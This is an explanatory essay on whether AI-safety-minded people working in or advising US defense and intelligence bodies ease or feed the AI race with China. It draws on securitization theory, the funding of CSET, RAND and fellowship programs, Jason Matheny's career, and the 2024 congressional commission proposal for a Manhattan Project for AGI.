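# Whether AI safety people in defense and intelligence agencies calm or feed the AI race with China

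## The people in question and the dispute about them

Some people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have taken jobs in American defense and intelligence agencies, or in the institutes and commissions that advise them. People who share their worry disagree about whether this helps. Some think such a person can talk an agency out of a reckless race with China, for example by pointing out that a hurried system may fail or that Beijing may mistake a defensive program for a threat. Others think the same person makes the race look respectable, because an official who already wants to beat China to the most powerful AI now has an expert adviser who agrees that the technology could decide the future of nations.

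*AI safety* is the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either through human misuse or by pursuing goals that nobody intended. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive work. *Race framing* means describing AI development as a contest with China that one side must win. A person can consider China a formidable competitor without accepting this framing, which adds the ideas that the contest has an end point and that coming second is a defeat.

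A *safety-minded insider* is a person who took a defense, intelligence or related advisory post at least partly out of concern about catastrophic risk from AI. The post may be a staff job in an agency, a fellowship on loan from a university or nonprofit, a seat on a government commission, or a research job at an institute that serves the security agencies. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on motive, and most people in such posts have never said in public why they took them. Funding from a donor who fears AI catastrophe does not show that the recipient fears it too.

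### The ways in

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) pays scientists to work on hard research problems for the US intelligence agencies. Jason Matheny (2017), then its director, described the work to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to put money and careers where they do the most good. A program manager, typically in their thirties, usually stays no more than five years and controls several tens of millions of dollars. Most people at IARPA are contractors, so people can work there without joining the government. Matheny also said of government jobs in general that a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth $1 billion in expectation. This calculation measures how much influence a person might have, but not whether that influence does good or harm, which is what the two camps disagree about.

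The money is easier to trace at the think tanks. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mostly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Grants of $8 million and $38.92 million followed in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* lists the three grants, which total about $102 million. The figure of $97 million that also circulates is the first grant plus the $42 million increase that CSET announced. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

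Open Philanthropy made an early version of the calming case when it explained the first grant. It wrote that national security policymakers often focused too much on technological superiority, which differs from security because it does nothing to prevent accidents or arms-race dynamics. Pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make those dangers much worse, and better advice might help. Open Philanthropy also worried that it might be too early to give useful advice, that attention to AI and security might bring on regulation too early, and that the center relied heavily on Matheny, its first director. It did not list the worry that a well-funded new center for AI and security, whose lead analyst had followed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, might itself intensify the rivalry.

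RAND, a much older research institute, does contract research for the security agencies. When RAND (2026) announced a new head for its national security division, it said the appointee had done research for the Air Force, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the departments of Homeland Security and Energy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). Open Philanthropy records a further gift of $2.5 million in 2025. By March 2026, one RAND division had both a center for the geopolitics of AGI and a center for research on China (RAND, 2026).

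Fellowships supply people to all of these places and to Congress. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began work in 2022, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year placements (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023). Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon said in its review of 2025, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that its programs had moved more than 150 people into technology policy over three years. Nobody has established how many of these people count as safety-minded insiders.

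The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, which usually go on paying them. Matheny used it at the White House to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month.

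Commissions are a less common route into government. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018 and made Matheny a member. A different congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024. The AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023 are a related case, but they are more like testing laboratories than security agencies.

### One career

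Matheny's name keeps coming up because he has used nearly every one of these routes and has said why. He began in public health. In 2002 he was working on HIV prevention in India when news came that scientists had built the polio virus from scratch, and he turned to defenses against engineered diseases. He recalled in RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022) that he got his introduction to the national security world by emailing Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range assessment. He spent time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, decided that others there were better researchers, and concluded that he could do more by steering government money to people like them. "That's why I joined government," Matheny told the 2017 audience. He listed AI accidents among the risks he had wanted IARPA to study, along with autonomous weapons and biological, nuclear and cyber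 threats. By his own account he fits the definition, though he was concerned about biological threats first.

Jason Matheny directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, launched CSET in January 2019, and served in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to a biography from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, his White House posts included coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council. Open Philanthropy had said that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if he left, but it gave CSET the $38.92 million in August 2021, after his departure. He has run RAND since the summer of 2022 and was still its chief executive in May 2026.

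Matheny's stated goals do not fit neatly into either camp. He told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for reducing the risk of human extinction, even by a tiny fraction of a percent. In the same conversation, he listed the competition between democracy and autocracy among the things that will matter most, and said he wanted RAND to know China as well as it had once known the Soviet Union. A year later, in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), he counted about thirty China specialists at RAND, compared with just under a hundred Soviet specialists at the peak of the Cold War. He said he most wanted to learn how Xi Jinping gets information about emerging risks and where decisions in Xi's inner circle might fail. That knowledge could be used to avoid a war or to win a contest. Asked what he would study if he had a free year, he chose guardrails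 for AI and synthetic biology like those that govern nuclear technology.

Buchanan has described a similar mixture of aims. He told the Washington Examiner that he had spent his whole career working to keep America ahead of China in AI and to make AI safe. The first aim is close to race framing, and he spoke of the two as a single mission.

### The criticism of 2023 and the replies

In October 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized a Politico investigation of the network, which found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators leading on AI legislation under the majority leader, each had a fellow, and others worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics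 feared that the fellows' interest in long-term risks would distract Congress from regulating technology companies now, and they saw a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Three days later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) separately reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on addressing harms from future AI and that some of the think tanks were pressing for tighter limits on chip exports to China.

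That December attention turned to RAND, which had helped the White House with President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND's spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday replied that RAND exists to research important topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Cruz raised the matter again in September 2024, in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee published. He wrote that the order contained all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress, and he complained that RAND had played down its part by describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions. He also called Matheny a trustee of Anthropic, the AI company, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

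When the hiring documents came out in 2026, Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the 1970 law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner itself acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them, in which case their money amplifies a view they didn't dictate.

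This episode is good evidence that the network had access to policymakers, but weaker evidence about its effect on a race with China. RAND acknowledged contributing to an executive order, and the fellows worked in the offices of senators who were writing AI bills. But the critics of 2023 mostly accused the network of favoring AI companies or neglecting present harms. Apart from the chip controls, little of the criticism addressed whether these people made Washington more or less inclined to race.

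### What the two sides believe

Much of the disagreement is about the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up worse off. For example, suppose neither country A nor country B wants to attack, but A starts a secret AI program to defend its computer networks. B's spies learn of the budget but cannot see its purpose. The same skills could be used in an attack, so B starts a program too, and A's analysts then report that B is arming.

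In an invented example, countries A and B each value the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If A's leaders think B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should hold back whenever *p* is above two thirds. An adviser could therefore lead A to race by lowering its leaders' estimate from 0.7 to 0.6, or to hold back by raising it again. If racing alone is instead worth 5, more than mutual restraint, A should race whatever its leaders believe about B, and reassuring them makes no difference.

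Advisers can also change that last number. They raise it when they tell a general that AGI would be decisive, and lower it when they say that nobody knows how to control AGI. But a safety-minded insider will usually say both, and cannot choose which claim the general will remember.

Matheny said in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023) that letting others learn of certain research programs creates a security dilemma, because foreign intelligence services may conclude that a new offensive weapon is coming. While he ran IARPA, the agency added questions to its review of proposed programs, including how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the work and whether the United States would regret having developed the technology if someone stole it.

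In online forum debates about the military and AI risk, people who favor working inside security agencies tend to assume that some rivalry is coming anyway. They argue that security officials will manage the American side of it and know more than anyone about making deals with rivals, so these officials need to understand the dangers. Supporters want analysts and program managers to read technical work on AI safety and decide in advance which systems should trigger nuclear-style oversight. They concede that officials may misunderstand the ideas or lose interest after a clumsy first pitch, but they see these as risks to manage. Some add that a bigger American lead would leave more room for caution, which is also an argument for trying to win the race.

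The doubters raise several objections, not all of them compatible. Some distrust the agencies because of their Cold War record, often citing the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66. Others want better relations with China while AI is advancing, and think that aggressive attempts to hold back Chinese AI endanger those relations. A more technical worry, drawn from Thomas Schelling's work on coercion, is that once the Pentagon visibly cares about preventing some disaster, foreign governments can use that concern to extract concessions. Some people fear an AGI under military control about as much as an uncontrolled one. The charge that insiders help turn AI into a matter of national survival draws on securitization, a theory in international relations of how an issue comes to justify emergency measures. Many participants hold a bit of each position, and think working with the agencies is sometimes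 necessary but still dislike it.

Neither side can check its claims very far, because much of the relevant work is classified. IARPA's program managers need top-secret clearances, and the agency considers before each program whether to keep it secret. Matheny gave his 2017 talk without slides because slides were harder to get through government review. Even the paperwork for Buchanan's hiring became news only in April 2026, after a freedom of information request. The public record probably undercounts restraint, because talking an agency out of a program leaves no public document, unlike helping to write a strategy or an export rule. Secrecy also lets insiders claim successes that no outsider can verify.

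## How an issue becomes a matter of national security

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory behind the doubters' charge in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). On their account, *securitization* is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Someone has to present the issue as such a threat, and other people have to agree. A large danger does not automatically become a security issue. Traffic kills far more people than terrorism in most rich countries, yet no government suspends ordinary law to stop it.

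### The parts of the theory

The *securitizing actor* is the person or body that presents an issue as a threat to survival. The *referent object* is whatever the actor says needs protection, such as a nation or humanity. The actor also asks for extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, detention without trial or war. The *audience* is whoever the actor needs to persuade, such as Congress, a president or the public. Until the audience agrees, the actor has made only a *securitizing move*. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, in *'Securitization' revisited*, quote the 1998 test that an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such."

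Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, was a securitizing actor in the months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The threat was the weapons of mass destruction that Saddam Hussein supposedly held, and the referent object was Britain, along with its allies. The extraordinary measure was the invasion of a country that had not attacked Britain. Blair had two audiences, Parliament and the public. Only Parliament agreed, according to Paul Roe's analysis, as reported by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, but that was enough for the war to go ahead. The invading armies then found no such weapons. The success or failure of a securitizing move therefore doesn't show whether the threat is real.

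Describing AI as a race with China follows the same pattern. An official tells a congressional committee that China may reach AGI first and that the United States would not survive as an independent power if it did. The official asks for a crash program exempt from the usual rules, and the committee decides whether to fund it.

The theory's weak point is its test of whether an audience has accepted the argument. The 1998 book requires only that the argument gain enough resonance to make emergency measures possible, and critics have complained ever since that nobody can tell how much is enough. One proposed measure is a change in policy, but policy changes by degrees. A hearing at which senators call China dangerous shows much less acceptance than a law that lets an agency skip its normal procedures. People who say that AI "has been securitized" can often cite only speeches. Balzacq, Léonard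 and Ruzicka add that researchers have mostly studied successful moves, so the literature is a poor guide to how often such moves fail.

### Who has to agree, and who gets believed

Thierry Balzacq and others distinguish people whose sympathy is merely useful from the *enabling audience*, which can empower someone to act. For a large American AI program, the enabling audience would usually be Congress or the president. Most safety-minded insiders never address either directly. They write for analysts, program managers and staff, who decide what to pass on to senior officials.

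Balzacq objects to the idea that the word "security" changes a situation by itself. Circumstances outside the speech help determine what listeners are ready to hear and whose warnings they believe. A warning about Chinese AI will be more persuasive from an adviser with a security clearance than from an unknown academic, and more persuasive during a trade war than in a quiet year. Insiders' government jobs make them more credible, but if the rivalry with China had already made the audience receptive, Washington might have adopted race framing without the insiders.

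Didier Bigo, a French political scientist, studies the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers rather than speeches. As these professionals keep databases, exchange information and assess dangers, they connect matters that once belonged to different parts of government. In Europe they came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as one continuous range of threats, without anyone having to declare an emergency. Tugba Basaran, whose work on airport waiting zones Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka also discuss, found that ordinary laws had created what looked like an exceptional policy.

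Bigo and Jef Huysmans argue that the security professions gain influence by seeming to know more about dangers than anyone else, and Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka observe that the presence of academics and researchers is generally enough to give that knowledge scientific standing. This is close to what the doubters fear, since an AI safety researcher could join a working group on Chinese AI, never mention "national survival," and still make the group's threat assessments more persuasive. The same account holds that some opinions within a security field carry more weight than others, so the researcher might lend credibility but have little say in the conclusions. However, most of the evidence comes from European policing and border control, and applying it to American AI policy is an inference.

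Huysmans found a further difficulty for people who want to calm things down. In the early 1990s a colleague was studying whether migration posed a real or an imagined danger, and the project made Huysmans uneasy whichever answer it might give. Huysmans explained in *The Politics of Insecurity* (2006) that security language organizes relations between people around distrust, whatever the analyst intends. Asking how dangerous refugees are puts them under suspicion even if the answer is that they pose little danger, whereas someone who treats them as a humanitarian matter can see them as holders of rights.

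Suppose an insider writes a memo arguing that China is further from AGI than the Pentagon believes. The memo may be correct and useful, but the insider has accepted the gap between the two countries as the thing to measure, and next year's estimate of it may be smaller. Keeping quiet would leave the Pentagon's exaggerated estimate of China's progress in place. Both choices have drawbacks, but the dilemma is easy to overstate. Where leaders would hold back if they thought the other side would too, a corrected estimate can change what they do, even if it is written in the language of national security.

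Correct information has sometimes failed to persuade. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, two prominent American scholars of international relations, argued publicly against the Iraq War and have complained for years about inflated threats. *The perils of realist advocacy and the promise of securitization theory* traces their failure to a belief that good arguments win in an open marketplace of ideas, which ignores the role of power. Both men were professors arguing from outside government. Their failure gives an adviser a reason to want a position inside it, but doesn't prove that the adviser would do better there.

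### Risk without an enemy

In a *risk-based framing*, a government treats an issue as a danger to be managed by precaution and regulation, with no enemy and no emergency powers. Olaf Corry, writing about climate change in 2012, called this approach "riskification." *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the idea to AI, using a scheme that separates threats, risks and normal politics.

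A government may worry that an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon. If it sees this as a threat, it looks for the adversary who would do it and may respond with secrecy and a program of its own. If it sees a risk, it asks what conditions make such misuse likely and builds in safety margins, perhaps by requiring tests before release, while accepting that the danger will never quite go away. In normal politics, it would weigh the tests against their cost, as it does with any other good. Much of what AI safety advocates want can be done without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that reporting requirements for AI developers resemble those for drug makers and the aviation industry. They think a system in which government registered, monitored and controlled every AI model above a certain capability would probably need securitization first.

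Risk-based framing can also do harm by spreading a vague, permanent sense of insecurity and encouraging people to police themselves. These dangers are milder than an arms race, but they may last longer because nobody ever declares a risk to be over.

Wæver preferred to keep issues out of emergency treatment where possible. The Copenhagen School, as Wæver, Buzan and their collaborators became known, regarded security as a negative, "a failure to deal with issues of normal politics," in a passage that E-International Relations quotes. Wæver also warned that those in power can use the security label to gain control over an issue. Moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics, or *desecuritization*, is hard. In the preface to Huysmans's book, Buzan concluded that it requires a political reconstruction as deep as the one that a successful securitization brought about.

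That is awkward for anyone who hopes to raise the alarm about AGI now, gain money and attention, and ease tensions later. But the case for normal politics depends on it being fast enough. Someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within a few years may think emergency measures are right, and the dispute is then over whom those measures should protect.

### Protecting humanity

In 2009, Buzan and Wæver extended the idea of securitization to larger groups. In what they called *macrosecuritization*, people treat many smaller security concerns as parts of one overarching threat. During the Cold War, for instance, governments treated local conflicts as parts of a struggle to defend the free world or socialism. In macrosecuritization, the referent object (the thing to be protected) can be a civilization or the whole species. In *national securitization*, it is the nation, usually to be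 protected from a rival state. In *humanity macrosecuritization*, it is humanity, to be protected in the case of AI safety from AI itself. Buzan and Wæver thought states and civilizations hold people's loyalty more durably than humanity does. A likely reason is that states and civilizations have rivals to define themselves against.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, wrote his dissertation on why states so often fail to act against dangers to the whole species. No world government can act for humanity, so the great powers decide. Sears argued that they can agree on extraordinary action when they see humanity as the thing at risk. They fail when each puts its own survival and power first and "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat," according to the dissertation's abstract, reprinted in the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

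Sears gave three explanations for which view prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power among states is
- how much power domestic securitizing actors have over the audiences that matter, and what those actors want
- what political leaders believe about threats

An adviser can do nothing about the first. The other two are where insiders could matter, in either direction.

The dissertation has three main case studies: international control of atomic energy (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and AI from 2014 onward. It also covers a wider set of episodes. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded at least in part. International control of atomic energy failed after a promising start. The great powers have not agreed on extraordinary action in response to global warming, the later "climate emergency,"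 biodiversity loss or the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, and the AI case was still open when Sears wrote.

The atomic case is the closest to the present argument. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. An international authority would take charge of the dangerous stages of atomic work, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs outlawed and destroyed first, and the two governments never agreed. The American plan would have required Moscow to admit inspectors while Washington still had a monopoly, and the Soviet plan would have required Washington to disarm before it knew whether it could detect cheating.

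Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control of the atomic bomb, and Stalin seems never to have considered it, according to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. If Stalin never did, better advice in Washington could not have produced an agreement by itself. The article it summarizes, *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears to explain why governments then kept the bomb. While the technology was new, people disagreed about whether it endangered everyone. By the time most of them saw that it did, governments had arranged their defenses around it and found it hard to give up. According to the summary, AI could follow the same path, because each step may look fairly safe and profitable even if the steps together are very dangerous.

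Under Sears's definition, a macrosecuritization fails when someone with a reasonable claim to speak frames a danger as an existential threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. One objection is that such failure leaves humanity in danger by definition, so pointing this out proves nothing about the world. Defenders of the thesis reply that its important claim is that national securitization causes the failure, and that historical cases could have disproved this.

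The reply is fair, but it solves only part of the problem. A historian who knows that the talks collapsed may conclude too readily that national fears had "won" beforehand. The definition also does not fit cases where governments reduce a danger for selfish reasons after an appeal to humanity has failed. And something other than framing may explain the successes. The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer had almost no military value, and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons suits the countries that already have them. Perhaps great powers cooperate when they lose little power by giving something up, and talk about humanity comes more easily in those cases. If AGI is as valuable as its promoters think, it would be among the hardest things to give up.

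*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) gives a different explanation of the obstacle, based on the atomic talks and the climate negotiations of 1987–1992. It argues that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" threats to everyone, which roughly means treating them as permanent conditions. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) emphasizes ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is, as a reason the nuclear powers won't disarm. Neither explanation suggests much that an adviser trying to calm the AI race could do.

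Humanity macrosecuritization can also do harm, even though it names no foreign enemy. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. For example, a government might set up mass surveillance to stop anyone from developing a technology that could destroy civilization, a possibility that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

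### Threats and risks in American documents

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined which of these framings Americans use for AI. They collected 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organizations, and the press, and labeled passages with 30 codes such as "risk," "adversary" and "militarization." They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

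Their clearest contrast is between President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on AI, whose members included Matheny.

| Share of all codings in the document | Biden's executive order | National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as mainly risk-based and the commission's report as threat-based, and suggest that the missions of the two bodies explain much of the difference. Each document used its favored code at least six times as heavily as the other did, and the report referred to China 696 times.

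The paper dates the report to 2019, and its reference list names the interim report of November 2019. But 696 references to China would fit more easily in the commission's final report, which came out in March 2021 and runs to more than 700 pages, than in the much shorter interim one. If the count comes from the final report, the document appeared under Biden, not Trump.

The two attribute the contrast partly to the institution behind each text and partly to the administration in office. They say that the threat-based texts came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-based ones from Biden's, but they call this evidence inconclusive. Their comparison cannot separate the two causes. One of Trump's own orders, from December 2020, mostly framed AI in terms of risk, which is weak evidence against the explanation by administration. Subject matter may also explain the contrast. The heaviest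 military emphasis they report, 43.7 percent of codings, comes from a Congressional Research Service paper on AI and national security. The Service informs Congress and has no defense mission, but a paper on that topic would naturally discuss the military.

Twenty-five texts are too few to settle such questions, and counting codes shows what officials wrote but not whether any audience accepted it. The study is better evidence that the two framings coexisted in Washington than that either drove policy. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, a nonprofit, and openly prefer risk-based framing.

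Outside government, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found more concern for humanity as a whole. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, called for international governance and treated AI as a risk to manage. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence 2023 statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which they class as a threat-based appeal on humanity's behalf. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was an exception, putting the United States and the "free world" first, so people who fear AI catastrophe do not share one framing. Even those who never mention China may be helping to securitize AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) counts warnings of existential risk from AI as securitizing moves themselves, because they mobilize political attention and institutional authority.

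### When a national measure protects others

If Sears's thesis is right, an insider who works through national security can do little to make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells see more scope for this. Borrowing a distinction from Buzan and Wæver, they describe a *positive linkage* between national and global security, in which a measure that a state takes to protect itself also protects others. For example, a government that fears a biological attack on its own people might make AI developers limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for dangerous DNA sequences. A terrorist who could not get help or materials in that country would be less dangerous everywhere.

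Even a measure with a hostile motive can reduce other risks. Washington might require AI companies to guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, purely to keep China from copying them. That would also make the weights harder for criminals and terrorists to steal. The two researchers see a precedent in biological weapons, which states gave up for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty. They conclude that what a government sets out to protect matters less than how it frames the threat and which measures it takes.

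Not every appeal to national security feeds a race. One test is whether the United States would be better or worse off if China copied a given measure. Americans would be safer if China screened DNA orders, but not if it began a crash program to build military AI. Protecting model weights is a mixed case, because better Chinese security would keep dangerous systems from criminals but also make it harder for American intelligence to see what China was building.

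National securitization can also do harm, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe. States that see AI as decisive for their survival are likely to militarize it, spend more on the race and take less care, and agreements become harder to reach. In the worst case they describe, a country close to a transformative AI system gives its rivals a reason to bomb its data centers preemptively. An adviser who persuades an agency that AI is a grave national danger cannot be sure which of these responses will follow. An agency has some reason to want restraint from everyone, including itself, if it hears that the danger is a system nobody can control, but if it hears mainly that China might get such a system first, it has a reason to move faster.

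## The 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On November 19, 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States race to build AGI through a program like the Manhattan Project. The proposal was a securitizing move, in which the commission presented China to Congress as a threat that called for a response modeled on a secret wartime project.

### The commission and its powers

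Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in October 2000. Its mandate, published with its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), is to monitor how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, report every year, and recommend laws and administrative action. It has no authority over any agency and no money for programs, and Congress can ignore its recommendations. Party leaders in the House and Senate appoint its twelve members.

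In 2024 the USCC held six public hearings, heard 59 witnesses and received further briefings, some of them classified. All twelve commissioners voted for the resulting *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). They considered ten of its 32 recommendations the most important, and listed the one on AGI first among those ten.

The government sometimes adopts what the commission proposes. The commission's second-ranked proposal in 2024 was to end duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800 that Americans buy through online marketplaces. President Trump suspended the exemption for Chinese goods in May 2025 and for other countries that August. Many other people had wanted the same change, so this is weak evidence of the commission's influence, but it shows that a proposal ranked high on the list can become policy.

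### What it asked for

The commission wanted Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It named two specific steps.

One of the commission's recommendations was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay for them. Congress usually appropriates money one year at a time, and a company may hesitate to construct a building for an order that might not be funded the next year. Despite the name "Manhattan Project," companies would do the work, and the government would be a very large customer rather than set up its own laboratory.

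The other step was for the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem." Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a supplier has to fill a rated order before an unrated one, and DX is the higher of the two ratings. If a hospital and a data center both order the last large transformer a manufacturer can deliver this year, and only the data center's order is rated DX, the data center gets it. The secretary already has the power to assign these ratings, and Congress would be ordering its use. The breadth of "ecosystem" was new, since the word could cover chips, cooling equipment and much of the electrical supply chain.

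Neither step concerns safety. The recommendation does not require systems to pass a test before use, and it assigns no one to stop the work if it goes wrong. It also leaves open what the government would do with AGI.

The commission's definition of AGI has been quoted in two versions. In the executive summary on its website, AGI systems are as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." The Washington Times (2024), a week after the release, quoted the commission as writing that they "would usurp the sharpest human minds," and so did MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commission must have meant "surpass," since "usurp" makes no sense here, and it probably corrected the text later. But a critique that the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely published on the day of the release has "surpass," so both versions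 may have been in circulation from the start.

Lovely noticed a worse problem, which the change of verb does not fix. A system can be "as good as" people without surpassing the best of them. A model that could do any office job about as well as a competent employee would meet the first half of the definition but not the second, so the managers of a crash program would not know whether they had finished. The second half is much closer to what other writers call superintelligence.

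### The case that China is racing

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued for urgency by telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. The Reuters story described the commission as known for hawkish proposals but included nothing to support or challenge his claim about China.

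Lovely searched the 793-page report for the evidence and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages that recommend racing for it. The commission had documented that China wants to lead the world in AI, but had not shown that it has a program to build AGI. Nor had it established what China's leaders are aiming at. Lovely compared the episode to the "missile gap," the false belief of the late 1950s that the Soviet Union had far more missiles than the United States.

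The commission judged that the United States and its allies had the advantage in advanced chips, and that the United States led in total computing power and in AI models. It found that China was advancing rapidly, but with "mixed success" across the field. The argument for a crash program therefore rested more on the value of reaching AGI first than on any evidence that China was about to do so.

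Lovely also found mistakes that a specialist would have caught. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and confuses ChatGPT, a product, with the models that run it. It calls OpenAI "a closed model," although OpenAI is a company. One sentence describes generative AI as transmitting algorithms into text and images, apparently a garbled paraphrase of a definition by the consulting firm McKinsey.

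One reader objected that this was nitpicking. The reader argued that people can be unsure of product names and still be right that AGI would be enormously important, and that criticizing them for such mistakes would spoil a discussion the country badly needed. The same reader complained that Lovely had relied on a Chinese plan from 2017, which is a poor guide to what Beijing privately wanted seven years later. Lovely replied that a commission whose top recommendation was an arms race should have had someone who knew the subject read a draft, and that the commission's failure to find evidence of a Chinese race was fairly convincing evidence against one.

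The reader is right about the product names. They don't affect how important AGI is, though they do suggest that the commission consulted few AI specialists before choosing its first priority. The lack of evidence about China is more serious, because "racing" implies an opponent. Even so, Lovely's last inference is too strong. The commission received secret briefings and delivered a classified annex, so it could have known things it couldn't publish.

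But Michael Kuiken, another commissioner, did not hint at secret knowledge when he explained the reasoning. In an interview with Axios (2025), he recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. Three months later he said he thought China was doing better than Americans believed, and "I assume that their best is behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025).

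The assumption that China is hiding its strongest models is somewhat plausible. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Americans. But no observation could count against the assumption, because strong Chinese models would be taken as a sign that China is ahead of expectations, and weak ones as a sign that it is hiding better ones. A policy based on this assumption would call for the same race whatever China was doing.

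### Where the idea came from

The doubters' case would be much stronger if people who feared AI catastrophe had brought this idea to the commission. The best evidence on who did is an interview with Kuiken, a former Senate aide, who described his remarks to the other commissioners as coming "when I put this idea on the table." At the hearing where the commission presented the report, he said that if China got AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage." Nothing in his public statements about the proposal suggests that he took the job because he worried about losing control of AI.

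The February 2024 hearing on emerging technologies is the obvious place to look for other influences. The USCC's transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), lists seven commissioners, not including Kuiken. Helberg, who co-chaired, opened the hearing before any witness spoke with an argument for dominance that did not depend on AGI. He argued that China has four times the American population, so if its workers became as productive as Americans, it could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military. "So parity means the West is losing," he said.

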